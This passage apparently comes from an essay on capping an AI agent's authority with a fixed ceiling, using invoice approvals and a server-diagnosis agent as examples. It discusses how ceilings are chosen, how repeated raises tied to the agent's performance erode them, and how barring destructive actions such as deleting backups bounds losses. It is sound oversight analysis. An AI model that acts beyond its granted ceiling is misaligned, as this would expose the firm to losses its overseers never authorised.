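If the ceiling B is too low, the agent keeps stopping, and if it's too high, the theorem guarantees very little. As with narrow grants, somebody has to choose it in advance, so a sceptic could say that any ceiling will be too low or too high. Zhang and Zhang concede that they have no general method for choosing B.

For C, the firm can at least work out the effects of each choice. Suppose that 120 of its 200 daily invoices are for more than $500, and ten are for more than $2,000. At two minutes per approval, a person would spend four hours a day approving invoices with a $500 ceiling and twenty minutes with a $2,000 ceiling. Raising the ceiling from $2,000 to $50,000 would save at most those twenty minutes, but would make the largest possible single loss 25 times as big. The $2,000 ceiling is useful here because most invoices are small enough not to need approval.

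The ceiling is fixed only for one grant. If an invoice for $2,300 arrives, a manager can issue a separate grant for a single payment of that amount to that supplier, without changing the ordinary ceiling. Even if the ceiling is generous, the firm loses less to honest mistakes while C's active authority is still $500.

New grants can undermine the ceiling, however. If the manager raises B every quarter because C has done well, the ceiling depends on C's performance after all, even though the manager approves each increase. The theorem still holds, since each payment falls within a ceiling that somebody issued. The firm would do better to base B on the loss it can afford, and to raise it only when that amount changes, for example because the bank has agreed to hold large payments for a day.

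The objection is much stronger for an agent that investigates computer failures, because any ceiling that lets it do the job will be broad. But an engineer who can't list everything the agent needs can usually name a few things it must never do, such as deleting the backups. If B excludes those actions, the agent could still take a server down for an afternoon, but the firm could restore it.
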